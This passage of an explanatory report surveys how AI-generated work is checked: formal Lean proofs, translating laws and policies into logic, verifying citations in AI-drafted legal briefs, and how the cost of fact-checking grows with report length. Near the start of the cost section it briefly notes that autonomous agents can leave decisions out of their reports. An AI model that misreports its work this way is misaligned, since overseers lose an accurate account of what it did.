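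*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. The new proof was a seventh as long and used a third as many tokens. Anthropic gave the agents a head start, with 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The run shows that more agents can greatly shorten the work, but not how long it would take from scratch.

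Machine-written proofs are also hard to reuse. About a fifth of the lines in the original proof files are exact copies of text elsewhere in the project, and upgrading Lean meant changing 26% of the files. Many of the intermediate theorems cover only the special cases that the proof needs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

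### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote more than 500 articles to prove that the list is complete. They announced the proof in 1983, but a gap remained until 2004, when two of them closed it with a work of more than 1,200 pages.

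Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a formal version of the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Staff at the company, Axiom Math, directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people.

| Project | People | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
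|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher directing | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | None directing | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 31 credited | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of source. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes turning a 7,500-page reference work on geometry into some 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page. The length of the formal text therefore seems to be roughly proportional to the length of the source. At the speed of Anthropic's build, the classification would take around 19 hours to compile on the same machine.

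Translating the proof exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification depends on. According to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in Walter's 1986 proof fails for one group, PSL₂(49). The error had been in print for 40 years in a field that many experts know well. With help from the group theorists Lyons and Solomon, the system proved a new theorem that filled the gap.

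In an earlier project, a team led from Tsinghua University spent about seven months formalising four theorems on the way to the classification, working from 1,037 pages of books and papers. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the AI system had to resolve conflicting definitions in two classic sources. A specialist reading either source would know which meaning applied, but Lean needs one explicit definition. When the system met a doubtful case, it stopped and asked a person.

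Axiom's final statement also depends on many definitions. Xena puts the essential ones at about 5,600 lines, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and he considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition left out a real group, the list would be incomplete and no proof could pass. The proof is weaker evidence against extra entries. If the statement says only that every finite simple group appears on the list, the proof would still pass with an extra item that isn't a simple group, and only a reader would notice the error.

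Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is serious work for an expert, but far less than reading 43.1 million lines of proof. It only has to be done once, because later theorems can use the same definitions.

### Laws, policies and scientific arguments

Proof assistants work outside pure mathematics when someone can state the goal exactly. For example, an AI system translated zlib, a widely used data-compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed file under a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem on fluid flow, by contrast, shows only that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Only experiments can show whether real water follows the equations in such conditions.

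Laws about amounts and dates are fairly close to mathematics. Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. Programmers and lawyers together put the code for each rule next to the legal text it translates. Like a typical statute, the language lets exceptions override a general rule. When the team translated the French rules on family benefits, it found a bug in the government's software. A Catala program calculates what the translated law prescribes but doesn't prove that the translation is faithful.

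A US tax rule shows what such a translation can lose. A person who sells a home can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they owned it and used it as their main home for two of the previous five years. A program can handle the amounts, the dates and the higher limit for married couples, but it can't determine whether a flat where somebody spent three nights a week was their main home. The translator has to make this a yes-or-no input, which somebody must decide from the facts before the program runs.

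Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use logic to test chatbot answers against company policies. A language model converts a policy document into variables and rules, which the customer can review. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, a model translates the answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that determines whether one logical statement follows from others, then tests the translated answer against the rules.

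Suppose a policy says that full-time staff may take parental leave after 12 months' service, and a chatbot tells someone with 14 months' service that they qualify. The answer doesn't follow from the policy, because the person might work part-time, and a solver can find that counterexample. But "may take" could give staff a right to the leave or only allow a manager to grant it, and the 12 months could include or exclude unpaid absences. Every combination of these readings gives consistent rules, and the solver will apply whichever one the model chose.

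Amazon's researchers try to catch bad translations by translating each answer several times and comparing the versions. In 2025 they reported soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never approved an answer that didn't follow from the rules. That figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the system failed to confirm. Comparing translations also doesn't help if the model misread the policy when it first wrote the rules.

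Scientific arguments lose more when translated into formal language, because their conclusions depend on evidence as well as logic. The 1980 letter about opioids reported that few hospital patients became addicted. A formal proof that opioid painkillers rarely cause addiction would fail, because that conclusion also covers people outside hospital. The translator would also have to replace "rarely" with a number, such as fewer than one patient in 100, and other readers might choose a different one.

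The writer could make the proof pass by adding the assumption that patients outside hospital respond in the same way. This would make the doubtful step visible, unlike in the papers that miscited the letter. But the kernel does not check whether assumptions are true, and only data on those patients could show whether this one is.

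## What can be checked automatically in a legal draft?

Software can quickly check whether a case cited in a legal draft exists, and a model that has the text of the decision is fairly good at judging whether it supports the point it is cited for. Most of a draft can't be turned into a formal proof, and no tool can reliably tell whether a brief makes the right argument. From January 2027, one US appeals court will require a person to verify the authorities and quotations in filings prepared with AI.

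The Free Law Project is a US non-profit that publishes court records and builds free tools for searching them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the project, describes four kinds of mistake that AI makes in legal work: citing a case that doesn't exist, citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, relying on a case that a later court has overturned, and making a weak argument or a needless concession.

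### Cases that don't exist

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

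A US case citation shows where a case is published. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 in volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database, has a free Citation Lookup page that takes the user to the cited case. If a user pastes in a whole paragraph, the page looks up only the first citation. Developers can send a whole brief to a separate service, which compares each citation with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find.

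The Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources* page reports that CourtListener covers over 99% of the precedential case law published in the United States, so a citation to a published case that CourtListener can't find is probably wrong. Unpublished orders are harder to check, because lawyers often cite them by a number from a commercial database such as Westlaw. Still, looking up an exact citation should cause far fewer false alarms than the title matching used by scholarly reference checkers, some of which flagged half of all valid references.

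The program also has to compare the names. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The address is real, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Three Princeton researchers asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and checked over 8,000 of the citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two fakes. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to verify.

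GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and today's models may do better, as they do with scholarly references. Charlotin has found fewer court cases with hallucinated citations this year and attributes the drop to better models and greater awareness, according to Henderson's ABA Journal article *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). Liu and colleagues reported in June that the number of such filings was still growing, but they may have been looking at an earlier period.

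A lookup only helps if somebody runs it and acts on the result. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Nevada brothels in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, worked with a local lawyer who used AI. The opposing side pointed out invented sources and quotations in their motion. The plaintiff's lawyers eventually filed an amended version, but it still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and a real case, *Marcum*, for a point it doesn't address.

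The motion relied on these citations to argue that Nevada law treats a contract made under threat as void from the start. Another lawyer for the plaintiff later admitted finding no Nevada law that supported this. According to Masnick's headline, the corrected brief had "more" fake cases, but Judge Andrew Gordon wrote that it "still" contained them, so the correction may have left old errors in place. The judge struck the filings and ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees. A lookup would have caught *Cross* in seconds but passed *Marcum*.

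### Real cases that don't support the point

To catch the *Marcum* error, a checker has to read the decision. Liu and colleagues tested how well AI agents do this and other citation checks. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 summaries of court rulings that older language models had written, and most of these summaries were wrong. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were faulty.

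The best agent, running on GPT-5 with access to legal databases, reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names. It also caught 95.2% of altered quotations, such as "falls within those carve-outs" changed to "resides within those exclusions". It caught 83.2% of misdescribed cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it often couldn't access the printed page numbers. Restricted access to legal databases also limited it in other ways, as it does people who can't afford a subscription.

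The agent's overall recall was 84.4%, and its F1 score was 55.0%. If both scores cover the same citations, only about 41% of its flags were right, and it flagged about 40% of the sound citations. At that rate, a brief with 40 sound citations would get about 16 false alarms. Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been right, because the test assumed the original briefs were accurate, and in a separate trial the agent found real errors in briefs that predate language models. The agent took about 15 steps per excerpt, and the briefs averaged 23 segments, so checking every segment of one brief would take about 350 steps.

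Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, removed the access problem by giving seven models the full text of each decision. They tested the models on the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 accurate explanations of decisions by New York's highest court, then false variants of them. Of the resulting 3,396 explanations, half contradict the decision and a quarter contain something the decision doesn't mention.

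The best models labelled up to 97% of claims correctly, whereas in recent tests of citations in scholarly papers, models agreed with human annotators about 70% of the time. The legal test was probably easier, because the planted errors were clear-cut and a decision usually states its outcome plainly. The models did worse when support was missing than when the decision contradicted the claim. If an explanation adds a plausible prison sentence that the decision never mentions, no passage contradicts it, so the model has to detect that the detail is absent. Accuracy fell most when the explanation mentioned a relevant precedent that the court hadn't cited. The models labelled some of these unsupported claims as supported, which is the more dangerous mistake because the lawyer gets no warning.

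Three quarters of the explanations in this test were faulty. In real briefs, the vast majority of cited cases support the point being made, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, which two master's students built. It extracts the case citations from a document, checks that each case is real and then checks that it supports the text. The tool uses Mellea, IBM's software for controlling language models. A programmer writes rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and Mellea prompts the model again until the output follows them. Mellea also works with models small enough to run on a laptop, which could matter to lawyers with confidential drafts.

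The team tried the checker on 26 public court filings that contained falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech's announcement doesn't include the share of errors the checker caught or the number of false alarms, so its accuracy is unknown. Even with those figures, the test would be little evidence of how the tool treats a clean brief, because every filing contained falsified citations. Mellea's rules can make a model answer in the required form, but they can't ensure that its judgement about a case is right.

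These checks are still needed when the AI writer has access to real cases. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper mainly about financial AI, describes an evaluation of commercial legal research tools whose makers had advertised hallucination-free citations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though the evaluation predates current models.

### Cases that are no longer good law

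A brief can cite a real case and describe it accurately, and still rely on a ruling that a higher court has reversed. Lawyers check for this with a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated each case. A later court may have followed the case, distinguished it (found that it doesn't apply to the new facts) or overruled it.

Commercial citators, which show whether a decision is still good law, have existed for decades, but they come with paid research subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one that uses AI, and is testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to create. AI-written briefs need this check because even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside, according to Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers.

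A citator's warning applies to a whole case, but a brief usually relies on one point in it. Suppose a trial court rules that a company broke a contract and awards $2 million, and an appeals court upholds the ruling but throws out the award. The citator will show a partial reversal. A brief can still cite the case on what counts as breaking a contract, but not on how to calculate the award. Flagging every such case would raise many false alarms, so a checking program also has to work out which point the later court rejected.

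A citator can also miss a change in the law. If the legislature replaces the rule behind a case, or a court rejects the same reasoning without mentioning the case, the citator may have no link to follow. Its results go out of date, so a lawyer has to run it again shortly before filing.

### Arguments that hurt the client

Harvey's test of AI-written briefs also found errors that no citation check would catch. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these errors can read like ordinary legal writing and cite real cases. Hicks doesn't report how often the errors occurred. The test used case law from CourtListener and records of federal cases, so it probably shows little about how models handle cases in state courts, where most US cases are filed.

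A landlord might sue a tenant who says that the notice to leave never arrived. The tenant's brief argues that "although the tenant received the notice on 3 March, it gave too little time". The argument about time may be correct and well supported, but the sentence also concedes that the notice arrived, which undermines the tenant's other defence. A program could compare the brief with earlier filings and list every point that has changed or disappeared. But lawyers often drop arguments or concede minor points on purpose, so somebody who knows the client's aims would have to judge each change.

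The number of citations does not show how strong a case is. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts, found that complaints flagged as AI-written cited more sources than others, but courts dismissed them more often. The study suggests that AI may make a complaint look more formal without improving the case. AI may also lead people to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped.

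Experts can help automate part of this judgement by writing down in advance what good work must contain. Harvey did this for its Legal Agent Benchmark, a different test from the one on briefs. Harvey built it because earlier legal tests covered only short tasks, such as reading a contract and answering a question. A language model, called the verifier, checks the agent's work against each task's list of criteria, and the work passes only if it meets them all.

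*Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on 40 of these tasks, in areas such as tax and company mergers. The tasks had 2,348 criteria in total, or about 59 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict as the reference model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 95.7% of criteria. That leaves two or three disagreements per task on average, and any one of them could decide whether the task passes. The study didn't compare either model with lawyers, so it can't show which was right.

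Some cheaper verifiers pass much more bad work. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus marked as failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs far less than Opus, passed 10.7%. That fell to 9.5% when the researchers told it to break each criterion into a checklist and to be cautious when the answer was unclear. Checking all of a task's criteria in one request cut each model's cost to about a tenth, but DeepSeek then wrongly passed 14.2% even with the better instructions.

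Small models also do badly at writing legal work. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests models, ran the benchmark in November 2026 on tasks withheld from the public. Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked 40th with a score of 4.17%, and GPT-6.1 Terra ranked 44th with 1.67%.

A list of criteria suits a benchmark because experts can write it once and use it to grade many agents on the same task. A real client's brief comes without a list, and a lawyer who wrote one that included "does not concede that the notice arrived" would already have found the main risk.

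### Contracts

A contract relies less on outside sources than a brief does, so a program can find many drafting errors by reading the document alone. It can use fixed rules to check for the two simplest kinds, undefined terms and broken cross-references.

Suppose a supply contract defines "Delivery Date" and then says that the supplier must pay "Late Charges" if it misses that date. To find undefined terms, a program lists the capitalised phrases and removes those the contract defines. Definitions usually put the term in quotation marks, followed by "means". If "Late Charges" is still on the list, the program flags it. To check cross-references, the program numbers every clause and looks up each clause that the text mentions. A reference to clause 12.4 is broken if clause 12 ends at 12.3.

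Conflicting clauses are harder to find. One clause may give the buyer 30 days to pay, while a schedule at the back gives 45. A program can extract both periods, but it has to determine that they apply to the same payment. It must also look for a clause that sets which part prevails, because many contracts let a specific rule override a general one.

| Check | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
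| Undefined term | A company name, or a term that another agreement defines | "delivery date" in small letters where the contract means the defined term |
| Broken cross-reference | A reference to a clause in a different document | A reference to a real clause that is the wrong one after renumbering |
| Conflicting clauses | An exception that the parties intended | Two duties that clash but contain no dates or amounts |

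A language model can help to match clauses about the same subject, though it may overlook some pairs in a long contract.

For years, software companies have sold tools that check definitions and cross-references, but independent tests of their accuracy are hard to find. A law firm could run its own test by planting errors in old contracts, much as Bianchi and colleagues did with research papers, and counting how many the tool finds. It should also run the tool on contracts its lawyers have already checked carefully, to count its false alarms.

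### The Tenth Circuit's rule on human review

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, had sanctioned people for misusing AI before it adopted a rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the judges told Moore to produce copies of eleven cited cases or explain how non-existent cases had got into her brief, and to explain why she had cited two other cases for points they didn't support. She replied more than two weeks late. The judges upheld the ruling against her and, as an alternative ground, dismissed the appeal as a sanction.

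In November 2026 the court adopted a rule for filings that use AI. As Henderson reports in the ABA Journal, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a person has verified all the cited authorities and quotations. From the start of 2027, judges can respond to a violation by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, dismissing the appeal, or deciding it against the person who brought it. They can also impose a fine or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

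According to Гоменюк, the court's September proposal also required a person to verify the legal analysis, and it would make the Tenth Circuit the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate AI rule. Henderson's account of the adopted rule mentions only authorities and quotations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, one judge's rule for filings, is broader because it covers any language that AI drafted, even if someone later edited it.

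Not all courts think such rules are necessary. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that lawyers already have a duty to check their filings, but told Reuters that the court keeps seeing AI-written material that nobody has checked properly.

Under the new rule, a clean result from a checker is not enough, however accurate the checker. A lawyer can still use a tool to open each case, find the quoted passage and show the most doubtful citations first. This saves time on searching, but somebody still has to look at every authority. At five minutes per case, checking a brief that cites 40 cases takes over three hours, even if the tool flags nothing.

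The rule may require too much of people in some places. If a program has the text of a decision, it can compare a quotation with it word for word and will probably miss fewer changes than a tired lawyer. Human review can also fail completely. Six of the campaign group's lawyers were on the Nevada case, and those asked to review a draft reply had not read the opposing brief that pointed out the errors. Requiring a signature doesn't ensure that anybody has read the cases, but it makes somebody answerable if they haven't. The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) suggests that person may have to be a lawyer.

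Automated checks may save more time for the people who receive a brief than for the person who files it. Liu and colleagues point out that when the filer doesn't verify the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. The Tenth Circuit's certificate applies to whoever files the document, so a clerk could run every citation through a lookup and a support checker, and read only the cases they flag.

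## Does the cost of checking stay flat as the work grows?

With today's tools, the machine cost of fact-checking and the hours readers spend reviewing flags both rise roughly in proportion to the number of claims, and the cost of comparing claims with one another rises much faster. Developers have cut the cost per claim severalfold, usually by accepting more mistakes. Random sampling keeps the cost flat, but it rarely finds a lone decisive error. Agents that make more decisions on their own add a different problem, because they can leave more of those decisions out of their reports.

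### Ten times as many claims

The machine cost of a fact check is the number of claims times the price per claim. The time people spend on it is the number of flags times the average minutes needed to resolve one. The number of flags depends on the share of claims that are wrong, the share of wrong claims that the checker misses, and the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake.

*flags* = claims × [wrong × (1 − missed) + (1 − wrong) × false alarms]

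Huang and colleagues' agent, DeepFact-Eval, costs $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 when it checks claims one at a time, or $0.21 when it checks them in groups of ten. Of their test claims, 27% were unsupported, not counting planted errors. Based on the published precision and recall, the agent flags about 12% of sound claims and misses about 21% of unsupported ones when checking one at a time. In groups of ten, it flags 11% of sound claims and misses 39% of unsupported ones.

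At these rates, a report with 300 claims contains 81 unsupported claims and 219 supported ones. The table compares that report with one ten times as long, assuming a reader spends five minutes on each flag.

| Claims | How the agent checks | Machine cost | Flags | False alarms | Unsupported claims passed | Reader's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | One at a time | $348 | 90 | 26 | 17 | 7.5 hours |
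| 300 | In groups of ten | $63 | 73 | 24 | 32 | 6 hours |
| 3,000 | One at a time | $3,480 | 900 | 260 | 170 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | In groups of ten | $630 | 730 | 240 | 320 | 61 hours |

On the shorter report, checking claims one at a time costs $285 more and catches 15 more unsupported claims, or about $19 for each extra claim caught. That is worth paying for a report on drug doses but not for background reading.

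The table's 27% comes from sentences that looked important or doubtful, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower. Nearly half of the unsupported claims in the test were planted, which makes the miss rate uncertain. Using the published accuracy instead gives 19 passed claims rather than 17. The table assumes that the agent reaches a verdict on every claim and does as well on long reports as on short ones.

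Five minutes per flag may be optimistic. Building the full set of 944 claims took experts over 400 hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of review. At that rate, the 90 flags would take 37 hours. Experts earned about $30 an hour, so resolving the flags would cost about $1,100, three times as much as running the agent.

The price per claim also rises a little with length, because the agent reads the whole report to understand each claim. A 5,300-word report is about 7,000 tokens, which cost 1.4 cents to read at the GPT-4.1 price the study used. A report ten times as long costs 14 cents to read, so the extra length adds about $380 if the agent reads the report once for each of 3,000 claims. At 30,000 claims, reading the report would cost more than the rest of the check. Giving the agent only the relevant section would avoid most of this expense, but the agent could miss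 context from elsewhere in the report.

More accurate writing reduces the number of flags but can't eliminate them, because the agent also flags sound claims. If all 300 claims were sound, it would still flag about 35, which is nearly three hours of work. A flawless report with 3,000 claims would produce about 350 false alarms. For the reader's time to stay the same when a report grows tenfold, the false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold, from 12% to 1.2%. The share of claims that are wrong and get past the checker also has to fall tenfold, or more errors will get through.

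Cheaper models don't reduce the time needed to review flagged claims. If the price of DeepFact-Eval fell by a factor of 90, as the cost of finding errors in policy papers did within a year, checking 3,000 claims would cost about $39. At the same error rates, reviewing the 900 flags would still take 75 hours.

### Checking costs far more than writing

A checker this thorough costs hundreds of times as much to run as the research agent. FutureSearch's *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* prices a research task at $0.05 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and $0.55 with Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus at high effort, which took about six minutes. FutureSearch sells research agents, and prices may have changed with newer models. Its benchmark scores each task for accuracy, and a report with 300 claims might well cost more to write than one task. But even if the report cost $5.50, ten times the higher price,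 the cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval would cost 11 times as much as the report and the thorough version 63 times as much.

The writer can take dozens of claims from one set of pages, but DeepFact-Eval runs a new search for each claim. It reads about 517,000 tokens per claim, or 155 million for 300 claims. Much of this work goes into finding documents that the writer may already have opened. Google's ScientistOne avoids that search by saving the evidence with each claim at the time of writing. Saved evidence doesn't replace a fact check, which has to look beyond the writer's own sources.

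### Comparing claims with one another

The cost of checking every pair of claims for contradictions grows faster still. The 300 claims form 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, and 3,000 claims form about 4.5 million, so a report ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. At a tenth of a cent per pair, the cost would rise from about $45 to about $4,500.

False alarms grow in proportion to the number of pairs. If a model wrongly flagged one pair in 1,000 as a conflict, the shorter report would produce about 45 false alarms and the longer one about 4,500. Some contradictions also involve three claims, such as a total that doesn't equal the sum of its two parts. A report with only 300 claims has about 4.5 million possible sets of three.

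To look for contradictions, a program can sort a report's claims by subject and compare only those in the same group. If 300 claims form 30 groups of ten, there are 1,350 pairs to compare. If a longer report covers more subjects, with 3,000 claims in 300 groups of ten, there are 13,500 pairs, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to length. If it instead says more about the same 30 subjects, each group has 100 claims and there are 148,500 pairs. The program could also miss a conflict between claims in different groups, such as an assumption in the methods and a forecast near the end.

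A language model that reads the whole report in one go doesn't have to list pairs, but it isn't guaranteed to consider every pair. As the report grows, there are more pairs it could miss.

### Cheaper ways to check, and what they miss

VeriScore takes about 60 steps and 100 seconds to check a text of 14 sentences: 14 model calls to find the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the results. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) replaced most of these steps with a single model call. Their program uses each sentence as a search query and puts all the search snippets into one prompt with the text. A small model then lists the claims and labels them. The researchers trained the model on VeriScore's verdicts.

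VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and their scores for whole texts have a correlation of 0.80. Their verdicts on individual claims agree much less. VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 17.6% a different one, and it left out 15%. These differences can partly cancel out in an overall score, but they matter to a reader who wants to know which claims to doubt. VeriScore also did poorly in Huang and colleagues' test, so agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy.

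The method is fast, but the computation it needs still grows with the length of the text. The texts in Rajendhran and colleagues' tests averaged 300 to 370 tokens, so a 5,300-word report would need about 20 passes of that size, and each pass would process only its own part of the report.

Another way to use fewer tokens is to search only for claims the model is unsure of. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a model label each claim from memory while extracting it. If the label is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability, the program skips the search. For the other claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, instead of using search snippets of about 24 words. It used 5,615 tokens per text, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE.

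FaStfact's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92.9% of claims when the only options were supported, not supported and irrelevant. Its average score for a text was also very close to the annotators' average, 0.780 against 0.792, but partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. FaStfact scored biographies too high, at 0.677 against 0.522, and answers from a benchmark of long writing tasks too low, at 0.774 against 0.889. Skipping searches is riskiest when the checker and the writer run on the same model, because a model that wrote a false fact with high confidence may also have high confidence in it when checking.

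In Wan and colleagues' formula, the number of searches depends on the number of claims times the share that need searching. If that share is 40%, 300 claims need 120 searches and 3,000 need 1,200. Skipping searches for the other claims lowers the cost per claim, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of claims. The formula therefore doesn't quite support their description of the cost as growing more slowly than the length of the text.

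Reusing earlier checks could reduce the work needed per claim. Wan and colleagues observe that repeated claims become more common as texts get longer, since an overview, the main text and a summary often contain the same claims. A program can check each of these once. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that groups related claims and stores the evidence it finds for reuse. This should help most when a longer report keeps returning to the same sources, and less when it covers new subjects.

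### Starting with the cheapest method

*CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) saved money by trying cheap methods first. It checks each claim about a dataset by turning it into a database query. For a newspaper's statement that Malaysia Airlines had two fatal accidents, the query looks up the airline's accidents. CEDAR hides the number "two" from the model, because a model that can see the answer may write a query that just returns it.

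CEDAR starts with a single call to an inexpensive model, which writes a query to check the claimed number. If the query returns a number of about the same size, CEDAR treats the query as sound and compares the two numbers exactly. If not, it moves on to a better model, and then to an agent that can explore the data. In one case, the agent's query for wine consumption in the "United States" returned nothing, so the agent listed the country names, found "USA" and corrected the query.

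The expected cost of checking a claim is the cost of the first method, plus the cost of the second times the chance that the first doesn't settle the claim, and so on. Suppose a cheap method costs 1 cent per claim and settles 70% of claims, and an agent checks the rest for 20 cents each. The average is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents, so checking 300 claims costs $21, instead of $60 if the agent checked them all.

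Checking 392 claims from newspapers, Wikipedia and survey summaries with CEDAR cost $18.12, or under 5 cents per claim. It found 89.6% of the wrong claims, and 59.7% of its flags were right. These rates are consistent with it catching 43 of 48 errors and raising 29 false alarms. A reader who spent five minutes on each of the 72 flags would need six hours, which would cost far more than the models. CEDAR also marks a claim as correct if none of its methods produces a query that runs, so a reader sees a pass for a claim that the system never checked.

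A checker can also spend more on the most important claims. If DeepFact-Eval checked 60 important claims one at a time and the other 240 in groups of ten, the 300-claim report would cost about $120 to check. It would miss about three unsupported claims among the important 60, compared with six if it checked every claim in groups of ten. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which claims are important, since an important claim mistaken for an unimportant one gets the weaker check.

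Similarly, a checker can stop as soon as its answer is stable. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Prakash (2026) added early stopping to a method in which a model reasons about a claim several times and a second model picks the best attempt. This cut the estimated cost by 43.7% with comparable accuracy.

| Way to save | Measured saving | Measured loss |
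|---|---|---|
| One pass for all claims (VeriFastScore) | 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore | 17.6% of claims get a different label, 15% get none |
| No search for claims the model is sure of (FaStfact) | A quarter of VeriScore's tokens | 7.1% of labels differ from people's |
| Ten claims at a time (DeepFact-Eval) | $0.21 per claim instead of $1.16 | Misses rise from about 21% to 39% |
| Cheap methods first (CEDAR) | 392 claims for $18.12 | 40% of flags are false alarms, 10% of errors missed |
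| Stopping early | 43.7% lower estimated cost | Little or none |

The rows come from different tests and their losses measure different things, so the table doesn't show which method is best. FaStfact's loss also includes mistakes on claims it did search for. Each method reduces the work per claim, but longer documents have more claims to check. For example, a checker that is 6.6 times as fast takes as long on a report 6.6 times the length as the old checker took on the original.

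### Checking a random sample

Random sampling is the one method here whose cost can stay the same at any length. Suppose someone checks 60 claims chosen at random and finds no errors. If 5% of the claims were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. This holds whether the report has 300 claims or 30,000. Checking the sample with DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time, costs about $70 in either case.

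The doctoral researchers in Huang and colleagues' study accepted at least 33 of 120 planted errors. If a person misses errors at that rate, finding none in 60 sampled claims shows only that fewer than about 7% of all the claims are wrong. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes a larger sample, about 300 claims with no errors found.

Checking a sample gives little information about any single claim. In a report with 3,000 claims, an error rate of up to 5% still allows 150 errors. If one of the 3,000 is a decisive mistake, such as a wrong dose, a sample of 60 has a 2% chance of including it, compared with 20% in a report with 300 claims. A 50% chance in the longer report would require checking 1,500 claims.

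A reader who knows which claims the decision depends on can improve the odds by sampling only from those. If there are 100 of them, checking 60 gives a 60% chance of including the decisive one. But the other 2,900 claims then go unchecked, and the reader may be wrong about which 100 matter.

Sampling suits an organisation that receives many reports from the same system and wants to know whether their quality is changing. Checking 60 claims drawn from 100 monthly reports gives an estimate of the error rate across all their claims. It can easily miss one very bad report, because errors cluster in some documents, as they did in the investment memos.

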